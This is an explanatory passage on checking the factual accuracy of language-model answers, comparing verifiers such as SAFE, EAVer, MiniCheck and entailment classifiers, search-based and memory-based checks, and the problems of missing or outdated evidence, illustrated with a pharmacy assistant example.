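VeriScore sets K separately for each type of text, at the median number of claims per answer, which was 32 for one set of prompts and 11 for another. That helps, but questions of the same type can still need answers of very different lengths, so Liu and colleagues replaced K with lists of reference facts for 1,096 prompts, taken from popular answers on Reddit or from the checked answers of four models. An answer's recall is the share of those facts that it contains. These lists resemble the physicians'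 checklists for medical omissions, although a Reddit answer is a much weaker authority on what a patient needs to know.

SAFE can make 13 calls to check one claim: two to rewrite the claim and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search Google and one to reach a verdict. Wei and colleagues tested it on about 16,000 claims from Min and colleagues' biographies, and its labels matched the human annotators' labels 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. They put SAFE's cost at $0.19 per answer with GPT-3.5, compared with $4 for human annotation.

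On this basis they first described SAFE's performance as "superhuman". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reasonably objected that beating crowd workers is not the same as beating professional fact-checkers. The annotators were freelancers earning $15 to $25 an hour, and they had to check claims against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of their "errors" may reflect facts that Wikipedia leaves out. Even if every label on which SAFE agreed with the annotators was right, it was still wrong on about 7% of claims (24% of the remaining 28%).

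Song and colleagues also pointed out that Wei and colleagues had tested SAFE's verdicts only on biographies. SAFE reuses a splitting prompt that Min and colleagues had designed for that kind of text. Another doubt was the cost, which depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4, the instructions for rewriting claims and checking their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, or about 43 cents for an answer with 25 claims, not counting searches.

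### EAVer and one search policy for the whole answer

All these checkers treat each claim separately. If an answer contains five claims about painkiller A, they search for painkiller A at least five times and often retrieve the same pages. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single small model to manage the whole check. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident in every claim in a group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short note on what it found, and uses it to check every claim in the group.

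To teach the small model this procedure, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write 1,447 worked examples with live searches. Claude could see the correct labels while writing the examples, but the small model had no labels when tested on new answers. An optional second stage corrected only wrong verdicts in otherwise identical examples, so the model would learn to judge evidence better without changing how it searched.

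The table compares EAVer with earlier checkers on two datasets. The detection rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker identified as unsupported. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The earlier checkers ran on GPT-4.1, while EAVer ran on Qwen3-8B without the optional second stage.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Detection rate, VeriFastScore data | Detection rate, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench |
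|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 0 | 25.8% | 38.6% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 31.2% | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 43.4% | 52.6% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 36.0% | 34.4% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 44.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore, a faster variant | 15.6 | 61.7% | 63.7% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 58.4% | 64.1% | 74.1 |

EAVer had the best Macro-F1 on both datasets and used about a fifth as many searches as the checker with the next fewest. It still passed 36% to 42% of the unsupported claims. No checker in the table comes close to the 90% detection rate of the imaginary pharmacy checker described at the start.

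Search did not always beat memory. On FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels, GPT-4.1 judging from memory had a higher Macro-F1 than FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore running on the same model. SAFE ran more than 100 searches per answer but caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did from memory. On the other dataset, search raised the detection rate in every case, though only slightly for SAFE.

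The way the checkers split answers into claims may partly explain this. Zheng and colleagues scored a verdict only if the wording of the checker's claim was close enough to a claim in the dataset, and the older pipelines split the FaStFact-Bench answers so differently that many of their claims had no match. The checkers were therefore not all judged on the same claims, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that adding a search engine is enough.

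EAVer can skip a search when the model is confident, which creates a risk for safety checks. Its verdicts were right 85.1% of the time at high confidence, 67.3% at medium confidence and 80.4% at low confidence. About one in seven high-confidence verdicts was therefore wrong, and the model may never have searched for those claims. If the assistant and the checker both learned the same outdated advice about painkiller A, both will be confident and nobody will check the leaflet. A pharmacy could require a search for every claim about a dose or an interaction, and keep the grouping and the notes, which save searches without this risk. When the researchers removed the confidence rule on FaStFact-Bench, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, still about half of what VeriFastScore needed on average. Accuracy didn't improve, so the extra searches would help guard against shared errors rather than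 make the checker more accurate overall.

### How laboratories measure factual errors

AI companies use versions of this pipeline to test their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes one. The reasoning model o3 first lists all the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt. Software then sends the claims, in batches of ten, to another instance of o3, which browses the web and marks each one true, false or unsure. No fixed rule sets how many queries to write or how many results to read. The second instance decides, so a language model is still the judge, even though it can consult outside sources.

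For prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a web-connected grader that separated major errors from minor ones. People independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people.

This evidence is much like the evidence for SAFE and has the same weakness, since the grader's developer settled the disputes. The 75% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims people judged wrong, because a grader that passes every claim will agree well with people when few claims are wrong. People assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the test could not reveal a dangerous sentence that the grader had skipped. The grader can still be useful for comparing two models if it makes similar mistakes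 on both. That assumption is questionable here because o3 graded its own answers in the benchmark tests, and the other models it graded came from the same developer. Web access should reduce this problem but not remove it.

More recent tests use harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reports results from a grader with web access on three sets of prompts: ordinary fact-heavy ones, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the rate of factual errors by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced it by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often ordinary users see errors.

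OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two checks on conversations that users had flagged. The first is whether the new answer contains any error, and the second is whether it repeats the error the user reported. The second is much easier to grade because the grader knows what to look for. A pharmacy could keep a list of every mistake its customers report and test for those mistakes whenever it changes the model.

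Anthropic also tests factuality without splitting or searching, by asking its models factual questions without web access and counting correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, which left its net score slightly lower. Such a test measures a model's factual recall and whether it abstains when it lacks the answer, but it can't establish whether a particular answer to a customer is safe.

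### The average and the worst claim

OpenAI's results for GPT-5 include both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI published these figures for ChatGPT-like prompts with browsing switched on:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
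| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 had a slightly smaller share of wrong claims but a slightly larger share of answers with a major error. That disagreement between the measures may be due to chance, but other gaps are larger. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of wrong claims fell by 26% and the share of answers with a major error fell by 44%. A company that tracked only claims would have underestimated the improvement, and with another pair of models it could miss a decline.

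Averaging is sensible for a benchmark because it uses all the information in a long answer, distinguishes a mostly accurate biography from a mostly invented one, and lets some of the verifier's random mistakes cancel out. In a safety check, however, it lets true claims outweigh a dangerous false one. If an answer makes 30 claims and the only false one is that the two drugs don't interact, it scores 97%. Another 30-claim answer with three harmless mistakes about the history of aspirin scores 90%. A threshold of 95% would block the second answer and send the first to the customer. The assistant could also raise the dangerous answer's score by adding more true sentences.

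The alternative is to score the answer by its worst claim, similar to the cap on the surgical risk score. Claim i gets sᵢ = 1 if the evidence supports it and sᵢ = 0 if not. Averaging gives (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n, while the worst-claim rule takes min(s₁, …, sₙ) and blocks the answer if any claim is unsupported.

But applying this rule to every claim would make the assistant useless. Song and colleagues' annotators could confirm only 55% of their 320 claims from Google results. At that rate, the checker would block 97% of answers with six independent claims. Claims from a pharmacy's assistant may be easier to confirm, but the checker would still block too many answers. Blocking only answers with a contradicted claim would reduce the 97% to about 16%, but the checker would then allow the statement that two drugs don't interact whenever the search found nothing about them.

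A practical rule has to be stricter for claims that could do more harm. The pharmacy could require supporting evidence for every claim about a dose, an interaction or a warning sign, and block other claims only if the evidence contradicts them. It could still track the average from week to week to notice when the assistant gets worse. Under this rule, the statement about the blood thinner reaches the customer only if the verifier finds support for it in the leaflet. This check works only if the verifier can tell a warning about regular use from a warning about a day or two of use.

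## Choosing what compares the claim with the evidence

To check the claim about painkiller A and blood thinner B against the leaflet, a developer can use either a small entailment classifier or a large general-purpose model with the passage in its prompt.

This choice largely determines how independent the check is. A large model was probably trained on many web pages about both drugs, and it can reach a verdict from those without using the leaflet. The checker then works like an LLM judge, even though the leaflet is in its prompt.

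### How an entailment classifier works

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim together and returns numbers instead of text. Many versions return three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a classifier with 435 million parameters and scores a claim c against the retrieved passages k like this:

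score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c)

The highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability can come from different passages. Suppose one leaflet gives an entailment probability of 0.90 and another gives a contradiction probability of 0.85. The score is 0.05, about what it would be if no passage mentioned the drugs. A pharmacy should therefore log both probabilities. If two leaflets disagree, a pharmacist should look at them, but if no leaflet covers the question, the software should keep searching.

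Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues (2024), in *Provenance*, built a complete grounding check from two small models, with about 300 million parameters in all. It works in five steps:

1. One model scores how relevant each supplied passage is to the user's question.
2. Software keeps the most relevant passages, typically three or four.
3. It puts the question and the answer into a template, "The answer to question … is …", so that a bare "4 grams" becomes a claim.
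4. The other model scores how well each passage supports that claim.
5. Software combines the scores by taking the lowest, the highest or a weighted average.

The last step, combining the scores from each passage into one, matters more than it seems. Sankararaman and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the checker scores a random good answer above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. On questions that need facts from several passages, taking the highest score gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for the weighted average and 0.23 for the lowest score. Results that far below chance are odd, and may have arisen because the false answers came from a different dataset. Taking the highest score still makes sense, since a passage about something else shouldn't count against a true claim, but it means a single bad passage can get a false claim through.

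They also point out that an LLM judge can hallucinate and a classifier can't. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a classifier can't invent a reason but can still return the wrong number. On HaluBench, a test that includes questions from finance and medicine, Provenance was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% for GPT-4o. (The GPT-4o figure comes from another paper, and about half of the answers were bad, so guessing would score roughly 50%.)

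Better training data closed much of this gap. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a classifier with 770 million parameters that learned partly from examples written by GPT-4. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For example, "These tablets contain ingredient X" and "Children under 12 must not take X" together support "Children under 12 must not take these tablets." GPT-4 then wrote one document with both sentences and others that left one out. A classifier that only looks for shared words will do badly on these examples.

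MiniCheck, trained on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing collection, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which at the time combined ten datasets of human-labelled claims. GPT-4 reached 75.3% but cost over 400 times as much to run. Splitting sentences into smaller claims before checking them barely changed GPT-4's score and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points. So although a pharmacy may need to split an answer to search for evidence, it can give the verifier the whole sentence, including its "only if".

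MiniCheck isn't fully independent of large models, since GPT-4 wrote its training examples and helped label them. But a model this small presumably stores little information about particular drugs, so its verdict has to come mostly from the passage. MiniCheck gives no reasons for its verdicts, its training data was all in English, and the benchmark didn't test combining evidence from separate documents.

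### What a large model does differently

With a large model, the prompt defines what counts as support. In a typical prompt, from *ThinknCheck* (2026), the model must decide whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document", and give a short explanation followed by YES or NO. The same prompt begins with the statement that the model has "access to a wealth of information", which conflicts with the instruction to use only the document.

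Sometimes the verifier needs outside knowledge, though. If the leaflet says "paracetamol" and the assistant says "acetaminophen", a verifier that doesn't treat these as the same drug will reject a correct answer. The pharmacy wants the verifier to use outside knowledge to match drug names, but not to supply a maximum dose. No prompt perfectly separates acceptable uses of outside knowledge from unacceptable ones, and people also disagree about which uses are acceptable.

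### Which is more accurate?

Disagreements of this kind distort the benchmarks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Four large models judged every item. Two people then reviewed each item where at least one model disagreed with the label and three further LLM checks found nothing wrong with that model's reasoning. Of the 344 items they reviewed, they found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the whole collection. One ambiguous item had "United" in the document and "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, in the claim.

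The researchers then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and re-ranked nine verifiers. A newer 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, even though its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

The cleaning may have favoured large models. Reviewers saw an item only if at least one of four large models gave a verdict that differed from its label. Each correction therefore moved the answer key towards a large model's verdict, and any wrong label that matched all four verdicts stayed in. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models tend to make similar mistakes. However, both reviewers had to agree before a label changed.

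Large models did better still when the prompt contained nine worked examples, and o1 with examples came first overall. Its lead over MiniCheck depended on the kind of claim:

| Source of the claims | MiniCheck 7B | o1 with examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (news, dialogue, chatbot answers) | 82.0 | 85.4 | 3.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 89.8 | 93.2 | 3.4 |
| Hover (several facts to combine) | 74.9 | 85.3 | 10.4 |
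| CoverBench (tables and other complex formats) | 59.3 | 75.1 | 15.8 |

Part of the difference comes from training rather than size. Adding 25,200 multi-step examples to another small verifier's training data raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. More recent comparisons show a similar pattern, with small differences on some tests and very large ones on others. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a checker that came within about 2.9 points of a leading model's balanced accuracy. It also cites a test on 495 claims in which a cheaper model and a leading one were about equally accurate but made different mistakes.

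In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), an entailment classifier was right on 74.3% of SciFact claims, while three open LLMs scored between 70% and 78%. On CliniFact, a set of clinical claims, the classifier was right on 27.0% and the LLMs on 79% to 84%.

How the researchers combined the classifier's probabilities explains much of this failure. Their software compared the probabilities of entailment and contradiction but ignored the third probability, that the passage does neither. For one claim, this third probability was 97%, but the software returned "support" because entailment had about 1.65% and contradiction about 1.35%. Of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, 978 got a wrong verdict, and for 61.5% of those the ignored probability was above 90%. A rule that abstained above 90% would have prevented those errors, but it would also have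 abstained on at least one claim that the evidence supported. Developers should check how their software uses a classifier's output before attributing errors to the classifier.

### Does a large model use the evidence?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a verifier used the passage or its memory, because both often lead to the same verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, distinguished the two by removing evidence. A model read a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences it relied on. Software then deleted those sentences and prompted the model again, up to four times. Once the evidence was gone, the correct verdict was "not enough information".

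The table shows results for claims from FEVER. Accuracy always means agreement with the original label, so a lower figure is better after a deletion.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
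| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The models in the last two rows were both right 96% of the time, so they would look equally good on any ordinary benchmark. But one kept giving the same verdicts when the evidence was removed, and the other almost never did.

Memory is only one possible reason why a model keeps its verdict after evidence is removed. The model may have cited the wrong sentence, or another sentence may also have supported the claim, so the later rounds are more informative than the first. The model with ordinary fine-tuning was trained only on claims that the evidence supported or refuted, so it may have learned never to abstain. The other model was trained for this very test, on pairs in which the correct response to missing evidence was "not enough information".

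That training lowered accuracy on one of the three other datasets. On claims about the climate, with all the evidence present, the model trained with deletions was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary model. On scientific and COVID-19 claims, the two models were within about a point of each other. All the models are small or old by current standards, and the study doesn't show how the newest ones would do.

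### Evidence found but not read

Newer models that search for themselves have a related problem. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied it using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, including football transfers, deaths, company results and new warnings on US drug labels. Because the researchers knew the old values, they could tell when a model had relied on outdated information.

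The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. When Luna gave a verdict on a claim, it was right 97.5% of the time with search and 55.7% without. Yet in 53.6% of cases it relied on the short extracts in the search results and opened none of the pages. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes. It cited an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

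The researchers then gave Luna and six open-model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. Answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Models that rarely open pages may be weaker in other ways, so these rates don't prove that skipping the page caused the outdated answers.

A more controlled test used 50 outdated claims about athletes who had changed clubs. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the right page in the search results, but none when the researchers put that page into the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The small Qwen3-8B improved less and still endorsed 8 of 49 claims with the page in the prompt, down from 16 of 49.

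To study such failures, Walters and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer of Qwen3-8B favoured the old club and the new one. In the failed cases, the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few, so the page had affected the model's internal state without changing its answer.

For the pharmacy, the study's most worrying result concerns drug labels, because the search extracts contained the new wording for only 5 of 62 label changes. A verifier given only extracts would miss nearly all such changes, however good it is at judging entailment. Having ordinary software fetch the current label and put the relevant section into the prompt is safer than letting the model decide whether to open the label.

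### Larger models and more roles

If a verifier makes too many mistakes, a developer might replace it with a larger model, ask the same model several times, or have several models debate the claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 real-world claims. For each claim, every system received the same evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

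In the system with several roles, two models proposed quotations for or against the claim, and software checked that the quotations were genuine. Another model call, the auditor, then read each quotation without being told what it was supposed to show. Software derived the verdict from the quotations that passed these checks.

| System | Correct out of 300 | Verdicts other than "not enough information" | Share of those correct |
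|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |

The larger models classified the evidence as insufficient much more often, though they were no worse at reading it. One claim named two men who had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the same crime and sentence without the names. The 9B model labeled the claim "supported", as the human annotators had, while the 27B model labeled it as lacking enough information. Of 105 supported claims, the 9B model confirmed 72 and the 27B model only 44.

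Whether such strictness is a fault depends on the use. A pharmacy might want it for doses, but not if it means blocking every leaflet that uses the term "blood thinners" when the customer asks about a specific one. The result is also weak evidence about model size in general, because the researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and compressed them to run on one machine.

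Extra roles did not improve accuracy over repetition. Using the multi-role system's verdict wherever it reached one, and the 9B model's verdict otherwise, gave a total of 195, practically the same as the majority of five at a similar cost. Swapping the models that proposed quotations changed the result on 8% to 10% of claims, about as much as shuffling the passages did, while swapping the auditor changed it on 19% to 20%. The auditor compares the evidence with the claim, so a developer who can choose only one model carefully should choose the auditor.

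Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B model on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because of memory or because a leftover passage happened to be relevant. But the multi-role system refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by using a genuine quotation from an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365.

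### The case for checking without evidence

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) suggest that a checker should openly use the model's own knowledge instead of trying to suppress it, because retrieval is slow and can return irrelevant pages that mislead the verifier. In their method, INTRA, a model reads the claim but writes nothing. Simple classifiers, trained on true and false claims, use the activity in each of the model's middle layers to estimate whether the claim is true, and a weighted sum combines their estimates.

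Across nine datasets and three small models, INTRA had an average AUC of 73.3. The same models averaged 77.5 when given five search extracts and prompted for the probability that the claim was true. On Llama 3.1 the two methods tied at 77.7, and INTRA took about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 84.0 from memory alone, so on these datasets a better model helped more than a few search extracts. A fairer comparison would have tested INTRA against a method that used whole pages, and nobody tested GPT-4.1 with search.

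*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches on the same answers, which two models gave to questions from six sets. It compares 13 hallucination detectors, which use signals such as the model's uncertainty or the consistency of repeated answers, with four fact verifiers that searched Wikipedia. Across the twelve pairings of model and question set, the best detector beat the best verifier in seven and lost in five, though testing 13 detectors and only four verifiers gave the detectors more chances to produce the top score.

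The two kinds of method also made different errors. When a method of one kind was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Combinations of the two kinds had the highest AUC in ten of the twelve comparisons. Detectors don't search, so they can't fail as verifiers do when a search finds nothing. In one typical case, a verifier found nothing about Taylor Momsen and rejected the correct answer that she had played Cindy Lou Who in the film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*.

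This study also compared two small classifiers based on BERT, a text-reading model from 2018, with two LLM verifiers, using the same search system for all four. The better classifier beat the better LLM verifier in seven of the twelve comparisons. So a larger verifier isn't necessarily better, even when the search results are imperfect.

Internal signals are therefore worth having, but they work only for what the model has learned. Walters and colleagues' study tested models on facts that had all changed after training, and the models' verdicts from memory were right between 46% and 58% of the time, close to chance. Internal signals also can't expose errors that the model makes with high confidence. Many of them require access to the model's internals, which a pharmacy that rents its model over the internet usually doesn't have.

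### Choosing a verifier and testing it

If a single passage states the answer almost word for word, as a label does with a maximum dose, a small entailment classifier is the sensible default. It is nearly as accurate as a large model on such claims and has fewer memorized facts to rely on instead of the passage. If the verifier has to combine several facts, read a table or apply an exception, a large model is the better choice, with the full text and a few worked examples in its prompt. The claim about painkiller A needs a large model because the verifier must match the leaflet's "occasional doses" with the claim's "no more than two days". In either case, internal signals can provide an extra warning, but they shouldn't be a reason to accept a drug claim that the evidence doesn't support.

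Whichever verifier a developer chooses, a simple test shows whether it uses the evidence:

1. Collect about 100 claims that the verifier marks as supported, and have a person confirm that the passages do support them.
2. Delete every sentence that supports the claim, and run the check again. The verdict should change to "not enough information".
3. Restore the passage but reverse its meaning, for instance by changing "occasional doses do not" to "even occasional doses do". The verdict should change to "contradicted".
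4. Run the original passages again to see how many verdicts change by chance.

The original passages matter because a verifier that always abstained would score perfectly on the deletions. Testing 100 claims can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a small one, because even if no verdict survives the deletions, the true survival rate could be as high as 3%.

The reversed passages are harder to interpret. If a doctored leaflet gives ten times the normal dose, a well-informed model may reject it, which would protect the customer if the leaflet really did contain a misprint. But a verifier that overrides an incorrect leaflet without reporting the problem can also override a correct one. The pharmacy can keep the benefit by asking separately whether the leaflet supports the claim and whether anything in the leaflet looks wrong, and sending any objection to a pharmacist.

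## When evidence is missing, out of date or wrong

The pharmacy's assistant told the customer that the manufacturer had recalled one brand of the painkiller last week. Suppose the checker searches the web for this recall and finds nothing. The assistant may have invented the recall, or the search may have missed a real notice. A customer who never hears about a real recall could keep taking contaminated tablets.

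### How much a failed search proves

Source coverage is the fraction of checkable claims for which the searched sources contain usable evidence. It limits what a checker can do, however good the verifier is. In Song and colleagues' comparison of claims with Google results, coverage was only about 58%.

Source coverage also affects how likely a claim is to be false when a search finds no support for it. The formula for precision applies here too, if an empty search is treated as a flag. Suppose that 5% of claims are false and that the checker never finds support for a false one. If it finds support for 60% of true claims, a claim with no support has only a 12% chance of being false. If it finds support for 98% of them, the chance rises to 72%. So a claim is probably still true when a search of the general web finds nothing, but a claimed recall is probably false when it is missing from a nearly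 complete list of recalls.

A search can come back empty for four reasons:

| Why the checker found nothing | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| No source exists | The assistant invented the recall, and nobody publishes notices of recalls that didn't happen | A complete list of recalls |
| The source is private or behind a paywall | The manufacturer wrote to pharmacies but not to the public | Access to the pharmacy's own mail, or a subscription |
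| The search missed the source | The notice names the active ingredient, and the query named the brand | A second query, or reading the regulator's list directly |
| The source is newer than the search engine's index | The regulator published the notice this morning | Reading the regulator's site directly, or checking again later |

The empty result looks the same in all four cases, which is why a checker shouldn't translate it into "false".

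Human labels have a similar problem, since FEVER's annotators looked only in Wikipedia before marking claims as lacking enough information. Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker that first consults DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and searches the web if that doesn't settle the claim. They asked two people whether the evidence it had found for 150 FEVER claims with this label was sufficient. At least one person thought so for over 70% of the claims, but the two disagreed on about 29%, so both accepted the evidence for somewhat less than half. Because the sample included only claims for which the checker had found evidence, the result doesn't show how many of FEVER's other "unverifiable" claims have evidence.

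Their checker has the opposite fault. It treats every claim as if evidence exists and has no proper way to report that evidence is missing. It was right on 93% of claims that FEVER labels as supported or refuted, but on only 70% when the test also included claims labelled as lacking enough information. Some of that drop is presumably due to errors in FEVER's labels rather than mistakes by the checker.

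### RealTiCheck and day-old claims

Missing evidence is most common when a claim is only hours old. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a checker built for such claims. It writes five search questions for each claim, including some meant to find contrary evidence, and collects the first ten results for each question. It then splits the articles into passages and uses a language model to decide whether they support the claim. The verdict is "supported" if a large enough share of the evidence supports the claim and "not supported" otherwise, but neither verdict means that the claim is true or false.

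On existing benchmarks, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Using only mainstream news as evidence improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. A majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than some other threshold, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that many articles about an event never mention the particular detail in the claim.

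Seven professional fact-checkers, hired for six days, then checked 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, against the evidence available at the time. Two people checked each claim, and a third gave an opinion on the 47 where the first two disagreed. When RealTiCheck required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, 88% of its "supported" verdicts were right. When it required only 25%, its F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. On the 127 claims where the first two fact-checkers had agreed, its F1 score was 0.87.

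The Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To pointed out in *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026) that the "not supported" verdicts were much worse. At one setting, the fact-checkers agreed with 84% of the "supported" verdicts but disagreed with about seven in ten of the "not supported" ones. A safety check that blocked every claim marked "not supported" at this setting would mostly block claims that professionals could confirm.

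These two figures also cast doubt on the F1 scores. If they cover all the claims, the fact-checkers must have found support for between 70% and 84% of them. A program that always answered "supported" would then have an F1 score between 0.82 and 0.91, so RealTiCheck's 0.83 is not impressive. Its 88% precision is better evidence of skill, since it is higher than that program's would be, though not by much.

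Some of RealTiCheck's mistakes came from evidence that confirmed only part of a claim. For example, an article might confirm that a protest took place without giving the attendance. Timing is a separate problem, and no verifier can fix it. Sprawdzam To notes that people may share news of a bridge closure an hour before the authorities confirm it. A checker that runs during that hour can correctly report that it found no evidence, even if the claim is true.

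### Outdated and conflicting pages

Old pages stay online after the facts change. For example, two sound engineers shared the record for the most Album of the Year Grammys, with four each, until February 2024, and many pages still list them as the record holders. Choosing the newest page doesn't always help, because a page from 2026 may list Taylor Swift as the record holder when she holds the record only among artists.

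Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. All of them did better with search. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 26.4% to 49.3%. The questions were unusually hard, and some came from a collection whose creators had revised each question until leading models failed, so these figures don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. Newer models would probably do better.

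To find the cause of each failure, the researchers also reran the question with only the correct evidence. If the model then succeeded, they added the other pages back. If it failed again, the other pages had misled it. These other pages were the main cause of failure for the two best models, which often had all the evidence they needed.

Hu and colleagues tested which pages do the most damage by giving smaller models fixed sets of pages that always included the correct evidence. For the results in the "filtered" column, a model first removed pages that seemed irrelevant or unreliable.

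| Pages added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | not applicable |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Outdated pages and pages about a similar question | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages alone did fairly little harm, presumably because the model could pick the newest page. Pages about a similar question did more harm. The last two rows include pages that the researchers doctored, some under obviously suspicious addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", so those rows show what could go wrong rather than what a typical search returns.

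The models judged pages largely by their dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and doctored pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Relying on the address is sensible if it belongs to a drug regulator, but a page's date may show only when somebody last republished it.

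An earlier study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion about where models fail. In it, 15 models rated political claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. The best setup had a macro-F1 of 0.90 with evidence from a curated database, compared with 0.27 without it. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the researchers concluded that the models were limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning.

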